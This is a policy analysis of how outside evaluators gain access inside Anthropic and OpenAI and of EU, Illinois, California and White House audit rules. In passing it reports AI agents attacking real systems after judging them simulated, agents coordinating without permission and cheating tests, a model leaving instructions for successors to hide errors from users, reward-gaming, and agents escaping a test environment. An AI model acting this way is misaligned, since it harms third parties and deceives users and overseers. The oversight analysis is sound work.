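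The agreement runs for eight weeks and allows extensions. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for the wider pattern it had to leave out of its OpenAI investigation.

While collecting transcripts for METR in August, before METR had reported anything, Anthropic found a set that its own earlier search had missed, and this led it to the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

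METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents by early December. It released two other assessments of Anthropic in the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on an internal version of the company's August report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

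For now, the public depends mainly on Anthropic's explanation of the four incidents, and that explanation has already changed. In July, the company attributed the first three mostly to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. After further analysis, it concluded that its models had behaved recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing.

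### What each method can establish

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown that its models could misbehave this badly. The company had never tested them on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution. An investigation after the harm can uncover such behavior even if nobody thought to test for it. It can also show what happens when hundreds of agents work together for days, which an evaluator with a week and a single model would struggle to reproduce.

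An investigation of an incident provides little evidence of how common the behaviour is, because it begins with a case in which something went wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 90% of the agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. Those agents were already communicating without permission, and most were trying to cheat on a test, so a company cannot use the figure to estimate how often an agent doing ordinary office work would attack someone else's systems.

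A pre-release test can measure that kind of rate under chosen conditions, before anyone is harmed. The tester can also change one condition at a time and compare different models. Anthropic compared models this way after its incidents by recreating the case in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating correctly that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world.

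Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Nobody could have learned this from the transcript alone. METR could not run the same experiment on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI could have made that possible by giving investigators supervised access to an isolated copy.

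## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI and had to ask for each dataset they wanted. A few weeks after they reported, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access close to an employee's. Anthropic gave METR most of that access in October. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November, and by early December one of them was complaining publicly about its access.

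### What Amodei and Altman promised

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators on an ongoing basis, whatever other companies did. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

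The idea had already been tried on a small scale in March, when a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how the company monitors its AI agents. The researcher found several new weaknesses.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators working inside a company could observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Evaluators who only query a finished model cannot do these things.

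Neither pledge specified which employee's access the evaluators would get, and a lawyer and a research director at the same company can open very different files. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI governance institute GovAI, offer a workable definition by comparing an evaluator's access with that of staff who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as their developers intend.

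### METR's terms at Anthropic

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic then became more open during the talks, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

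On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the result. The company is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings, without approval but subject to redactions it can publicly challenge |
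| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at the second level |

Six METR employees work at the third level. They have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, which comes close to Charnock and colleagues' definition of that level. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. This matters after the dismissals at OpenAI because employees have less reason to fear conversations that their company encourages.

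Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from evaluators. The first two exclusions are ordinary. Withholding architecture is more debatable because it can affect how easily anyone can monitor a model. Anthropic worries about leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors, and METR signed an agreement with OpenAI a month later. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when an assessment needs them.

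Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can describe what kind of material was removed and say whether it agrees. Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of the February risk report, so these terms are a clear improvement.

SecureBio has much weaker rights. It works at the first level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The tightest control over publication is an odd choice for this chapter, because Anthropic had just had to correct its previous report on the same subject. Some findings about biological weapons should stay secret, but narrow redactions could protect them without giving Anthropic the power to block the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the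 review.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined practice.

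After its hacking incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Six people reading 50 each a day would need more than 4,000 years to get through them. METR will have to rely on AI tools for most of the reading, as it did at OpenAI. Six people can still investigate a few questions thoroughly, and conversations with staff should help them choose which ones.

### An early finding, and what Anthropic removed from it

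METR published two reports on Anthropic on November 5. One drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI was responsible for much of the difference. It also compared the public version of the August risk report with a private one, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

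Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described these reports as separate from the embedded team's work, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But they are the best available guide to what deep access can produce. METR could use a company's own data to contradict that company's public account, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

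Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster.

That danger is real and will recur for METR's embedded team. How quickly AI is speeding up AI research is among the most important facts about Anthropic's risks, but it is also one of the company's most valuable secrets. A rule that allows only sensitive information to be redacted doesn't settle such a case, because the information is sensitive and the public needs it. METR's right to object publicly helps, but readers who can't see the numbers still have to decide whom to trust.

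One solution would be to give the full estimate to people who can act on it and are bound to secrecy, such as the company's board or a government body, and to publish a range wide enough to hide the causes. For example, METR's public statement that progress had roughly doubled was useful to readers without showing competitors how to do the same.

### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Anthropic first chose a very different kind of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and announced the partnership on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves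 fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

Unlike METR, Accenture gets its money directly from Anthropic. Anthropic says that in the long term the funding should come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) centres on this admission.

The evaluation fee is probably a smaller conflict of interest than Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, because a damaging report from Faculty could hurt Accenture's own sales. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations and agreed to build products together for banks, healthcare and the public sector. Accenture also planned to train about 30,000 staff on Claude and to give tens of thousands of its developers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Amodei called it Anthropic's largest deployment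 so far.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes the AEF-1 standard for evaluators' working conditions. The signatories set three minimum conditions for an embedded evaluator:

- No frontier AI company should own or govern it.
- It should have no other significant commercial business with such companies.
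- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the second condition. A global consulting firm can survive losing one partner more easily than a small nonprofit can survive losing access to one developer, so "significant" could arguably depend on the evaluator's size. But the firm's size has little bearing on the people inside Accenture who now make their living from Claude.

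The conflict matters mainly when Accenture finds nothing wrong. If Faculty reports a broken safeguard, Anthropic can check the finding and fix the safeguard, whatever Faculty's motives. A report of no faults would be much less informative. Accenture's experience with businesses that use AI could help it find faults METR would miss, so Anthropic has reason to hire it, as long as Anthropic doesn't present Accenture's approval as independent assurance. In October, Anthropic said its other evaluators had more limited access and publication rights than METR.

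### OpenAI's four agreements

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. It wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
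|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
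| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems |

Reinforcement learning is the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run. It had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour across OpenAI's models, including analysis of internal incidents. A second METR assessment, of the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, still depends on agreement about its scope.

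Apollo's work is the most ambitious of the four. Six people will spend four months testing four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect it.

There are good reasons to doubt the first claim. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has published evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Earlier joint research by Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly put satisfying the grader ahead of doing what the user had asked. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*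 (2026) lists this work among several joint projects, one of which tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. That experience should help Apollo, but Apollo may also end up judging methods it helped to develop.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

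Transluce can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It controls the text of its report, subject to OpenAI's redactions, but may not publish any results about internal-only models. The public will therefore not see its results for the newest and least tested models, though a board committee will receive the complete report.

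Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an outside check. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It will use its own software to help monitor and debug training. OpenAI's researchers are its main audience, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little basis for judging whether OpenAI's claims are true.

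### What Apollo may do with what employees tell it

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may withhold evidence from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to intellectual property, but not because the evidence could look bad.

Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It must either establish the fact independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

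The rule is sensible because people misremember things, and an engineer may know only part of what happened. A financial auditor would also look for records before relying on a remark made in a corridor. Apollo can still use the remark as a lead.

This rule becomes a problem when combined with OpenAI's other powers. Apollo would need the monitoring logs to confirm the engineer's story without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI may decide whether Apollo gets them. Apollo may also speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, and must keep a record of formal conversations. Apollo can disclose a refused attestation, but after the dismissals an engineer may decide to say nothing, which would leave Apollo with no conversation to disclose.

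OpenAI could fix much of this by committing in writing not to penalise authorised employees for what they tell assessors within the agreed scope. It could also have a board committee decide disputed requests for attestation, rather than leaving them to the managers whose work is under review.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Several people familiar with the work think it did not. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that before he left he watched outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised access.

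Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Access to Slack would let assessors see what employees say to each other about a problem before anyone writes an official account. Without it, assessors may also not know which documents to request.

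Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi adds that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic had said that this kind of check was one of the main things embedded evaluators should do.

OpenAI responds that nobody has yet established standards for embedded assessments. It says it designed the terms with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the work. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors receive what each assessment needs, which in some cases includes source code and training data.

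thezvi welcomes OpenAI's programme because narrow pilots are a reasonable way to start something new and most evaluators had never seen this much of OpenAI before. thezvi also calls the choice of partners good. But Altman promised employee-like access, and OpenAI has plainly not provided that so far. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards a month earlier and gave METR much more access, so the lack of standards doesn't explain the gap.

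It should be clear fairly soon whether the pilots lead to something better. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second visit of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI offers only the same access as in the first visit, it will be much harder to describe the first phase as a cautious start.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

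In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was interpreting the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Nightingale's researchers predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision publicly while talks continued. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

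In the agreement, OpenAI divided Apollo's work into two stages, which may explain part of the disagreement. A single training run is a plausible place to begin the first stage, but it can't be enough for the whole assessment. The third claim is about what models did later, when OpenAI's staff used them for ordinary work, and training records don't show that.

Even the first claim needs evidence from more than one run. Suppose Apollo starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that training encouraged subversion somewhere, and that it would certainly notice the evidence in any material it saw. Suppose also that, if the problem exists, there is a 60% chance that the evidence is in this run. If Apollo then finds nothing in this run, it should lower its estimate from 20% to about 9%. If there were a 20% chance that the evidence was in this run, the estimate would fall only to about 17%.

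Rewards are a likely source of the problem, so the largest run is a good choice if OpenAI can share only one. But the claim that "training did not incentivize subversion" covers all of a model's training. OpenAI should either show Apollo the rest of the training or narrow the claim to what Apollo has seen.

Apollo's decision to complain now also has some merit. Chen has a point that public pressure makes negotiation harder, and a company may hesitate to invite a critic back. But if Apollo had waited for its final report, it could only have told readers that it lacked the evidence, and by then it would have been months too late for anyone to supply it.

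### Protecting secrets without controlling the evaluator

Developers have legitimate reasons to worry about giving evaluators this much access. A careless or dishonest evaluator could give a competitor the details of a training method. If attackers compromised an evaluator's access, they might be able to steal a model's weights, remove its safety controls or plant a hidden weakness. Evaluators may also accidentally learn confidential information by overhearing a conversation or seeing a screen.

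Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can reduce some of these risks. A remote evaluator's login details travel over the internet and, if stolen, can remain usable for months. An on-site evaluator can use a company computer that never leaves the building. Reuters reported that researchers from METR and Redwood worked this way, accompanied by OpenAI staff, during the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring system.

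Other industries have dealt with similar problems. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts examine a company's source code on secured computers and can't take copies. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar waiting period before an evaluator could join a competing developer. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join one immediately.

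Evaluators can take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. Under its agreement with Anthropic, even METR researchers working with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's material.

Company laptops, read-only access and waiting periods protect secrets and reduce an evaluator's independence very little, because they don't affect what the evaluator concludes. Approval of individual staff is riskier, because a company could use a security check to exclude a persistent critic. Escorts are a bigger problem in interviews, since few employees will criticise a safety team in front of one of its managers. A developer could address both concerns by giving written reasons when it rejects an evaluator, and by having its security staff search the room and leave before the interview begins.

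Legal risk gives developers another incentive to limit what evaluators learn. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and a court could also order the disclosure of an evaluator's notes. OpenAI has an immediate reason to consider this risk, because California sued it in November, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept such risks, because an assessment that cannot expose wrongdoing provides little assurance.

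The suggestion that a contract could let a developer withdraw before an evaluator publishes is less convincing, because a developer that could withdraw after reading a draft could in effect veto publication. If reluctant companies won't take part without such a clause, the evaluator should at least be free to announce that the company withdrew and when.

### Continuous access and a route to the board

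Charnock and colleagues organise the design of an embedded assessment around seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect both sides, what they publish, and where they take a concern that the company ignores. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to their recommendations than OpenAI's pilots do, mainly because it is broader and is intended to last longer.

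They want evaluators to cover, at a minimum, how the company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. METR can report on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices in general, so it could cover all three. OpenAI's first phase focuses on alignment and on the company's tests and safeguards. None of the four announced scopes is specifically about agents' permissions, although OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July.

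They also recommend that evaluators stay on continuously, because a company's models and internal systems constantly change. Between September and November, OpenAI cancelled one version of its Astra model and released another. An evaluator who studies a single training run for a few weeks may publish a careful report about a model that the company has already replaced. Continuous access also lets the evaluator test whether a fix worked.

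The drawback is that evaluators who share an office with a safety team for years may come to see its problems the way the team does. Rotating some of the staff each year, as banking supervisors do, would reduce this risk, but it would require training new people in a field where few are qualified.

Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a detailed report at least every three months, with the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. A fixed schedule also lets outsiders know to ask why when a report is late, an advantage they don't discuss at length. Apollo has promised two reports and Transluce one, but Apollo's final report has no public date, so a long delay would be hard to distinguish from slow work.

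The company should then publish its response, including which recommendations it will adopt and by when. After the gpt-oss review, METR had to compile that list itself.

Transluce has the clearest route for escalating a serious disagreement. It can go from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings. It can also approach the committee directly if the earlier steps are not enough. Nathan Labenz had no such formal procedure when he became worried about GPT-4 in 2022.

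Because a board can still decide not to act, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body as embedded assessments mature. This would require contracts that let evaluators disclose those concerns and a government office with the expertise to understand them and the power to respond.

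## Laws and agreements that call for outside testing

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work there by invitation, on terms each company negotiated. A European code of practice, an Illinois law and an agreement with the White House call for outside checks at several companies at once, though the checks themselves are quite different:

| | EU code of practice | Illinois law | White House Accord |
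|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces a check | Companies that signed, for their most powerful models | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Six companies that signed |
| Who does it | Qualified independent evaluators | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Access | "Appropriate" access, usually for at least 20 business days | All materials reasonably necessary | Not specified |
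| Who sees the result | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The state and the public, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows a bad result | The developer must reduce the risk or hold the model back | Publication, and a possible fine | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |

### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations have extra duties, because these models could pose "systemic" risks, such as helping people make weapons or escaping human control. These developers must evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but the Act gives little detail about how.

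The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in that detail. Signing is voluntary. Regulators will assume that a company following the code meets the matching requirements of the Act, while a company that does not sign has to show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026.

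Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. Under one, a developer can skip the outside test if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, based on benchmark scores, architecture and other characteristics. In practice this exception mostly covers updates to a company's own models, because developers rarely know enough about a competitor's models to make the comparison.

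The other exception applies when a developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. This is reasonable in a field this small, but it is also easier to abuse, because the developer's own terms affect who is available. For example, an evaluator that needs a month may turn down an offer of four days.

The developer then compares the estimated risks with limits it chose itself in advance, and should release the model only if every risk is within them. Even if an outside evaluator shows that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can still decide that the risk is tolerable. The AI Office receives the developer's report and any available reports from external evaluators. The public gets a summary only if the model may be riskier than comparable ones already on the EU market, and only as far as necessary to deal with the risk.

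Under the Act as legislators adopted it, the duties for new models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. As of December 2026, a signatory that ignores Appendix 3.5 breaks only a voluntary code, but it loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act.

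### What counts as appropriate access

The code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without saying exactly what that is. It mentions three standards that could meet the description: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a level of access for each:

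| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: best practice | Black-box, with the model's reasoning and versions that refuse nothing | System prompt, outline of training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2: state of the art | Grey-box, with fine-tuning and word probabilities | Also the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
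| 3: more innovative | White-box | Also detailed training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or when the release depends on the result |

Even the first level is much better than an ordinary user's access, because the evaluator can switch off the filters around the model and test checkpoints from different stages of training. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, which the Alignment Research Center lacked when it tested GPT-4.

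Level 2 also saves time. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can see the probability of each word can read the 1-in-1,000 probability directly.

More access of one kind does not fully make up for less of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a hidden trigger in a model can be very hard to find by querying the model, even for an evaluator who has the complete training data. Similarly, a long set of internal test reports is of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read it.

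Deeper access has drawbacks for the developer. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, staff have to supervise the work, and a long test may delay the release. The model may also change so much during those 20 days that the results describe a different version. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards, such as confidentiality agreements and access that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, can handle most of the security risk. They consider Level 2 access "clearly within reach" for frontier companies but found no case of outsiders testing a closed model with Level 3 access.

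The weak point of this scheme is that the minimum would be low if every developer provided little. The code defines best practice by what developers generally accept, and Charnock and colleagues inferred the levels partly from what companies had publicly said they provide. The researchers acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that meeting best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

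The 20-business-day period is firmer because it is written into the code. The shorter pre-release tests of 2026 do not prove a breach, since under the code 20 days is appropriate for most systemic risks, not all. Some evaluators may also have had more time without reporting it. The testing period is still the easiest part of the rule for a regulator to check.

### Illinois requires an audit

American states began by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report certain serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December and which legislators later amended, has much the same requirements. Campaigners wanted both laws to require outside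 audits, but that requirement was dropped from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires certain AI developers to hire a third party every year, starting January 1, 2028, to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act, Senate Bill 315, in early July 2026, after the state House had passed it 110 to 0 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

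The developer may pay the auditor, but payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Accenture is Anthropic's business partner, so it would probably struggle to qualify as Anthropic's auditor.

The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This is better than having to negotiate for access, as happened at OpenAI. The developer can still require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

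Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The law gives officials only a redacted copy, even on request, so they may know no more than the public. Some legal summaries, including National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, wrongly say that the state receives the full report.

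The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. An Illinois developer may well worry more about publication than about the fine, especially if it is about to sell shares or is defending a lawsuit.

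### California regulates the auditors

California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited. Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they work together.

Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state from January 1, 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. Every report must describe the audit's limitations, which would make it harder for a company to quote a favourable conclusion without its caveats.

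SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors that can show expertise in AI risks. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the developer's having had an audit under this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers a reason to seek an audit, but also to look for a lenient auditor, so the law's effect depends heavily on the state's criteria for the credential, which are due by May 1, 2027.

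California may go further. On November 18, four experts Governor Newsom had convened recommended that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they also want the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, and to have the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Lawmakers could not introduce bills based on these proposals until the legislature returned on December 7.

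### The federal bill and the White House Accord

Members of Congress from both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would create national standards for independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and that developers' duties would depend on their size. Its sponsors want to avoid differing state rules.

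Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill's use of a single standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government would license competing organisations to check whether developers meet it, and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable. But Fathom wanted officials to have more power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. OpenAI endorsed the idea of mandatory outside audits in September, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported. In November, Newsom was still complaining about the lack of federal rules.

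The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Each company promised to set internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether they work, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

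The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties, puts no agency in charge and has no detailed standard for what an auditor must test. The text does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

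The companies met administration officials on December 3 and agreed on a timetable, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

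An audit needs a standard to check against, but the companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. An auditor could use the time to learn how the company works, and might improve the standards by pointing out which ones it can't test. But a company that wants a quick endorsement could ask for a report before there are standards to measure it against. Anthropic and OpenAI could presumably meet the December deadline easily by counting evaluators they already work with, without any new scrutiny.

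### Following a policy is different from being safe

An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company wrote, published and followed the required safety framework, while an external evaluator under the EU code tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

Suppose a developer's framework promises a biology test before every release and treats a score above 80% as dangerous. A new model scores 70%, the right committee approves it, and the company releases it. A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong, because the company followed its policy. But the model could still be dangerous if the test was too easy to fool or if models become dangerous at 60%. A company could also break its own rules, for example by publishing a document late, and still release a harmless model.

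In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the company's staff survey could not support its risk rating. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had carried out the survey could have confirmed that it had and missed this problem.

Compliance audits can also find dangers that model tests miss. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were switched off on its contractors' platforms, and even a perfect test of the filters would not have revealed this. Someone had to compare the company's description of its safeguards with what its systems were doing.

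A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 lists an audit of compliance with state law separately from an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The White House Accord falls between the two, since its auditors are supposed to check that controls work as intended. That is more useful than checking only that the controls exist, but a control can work as intended and still be too weak.

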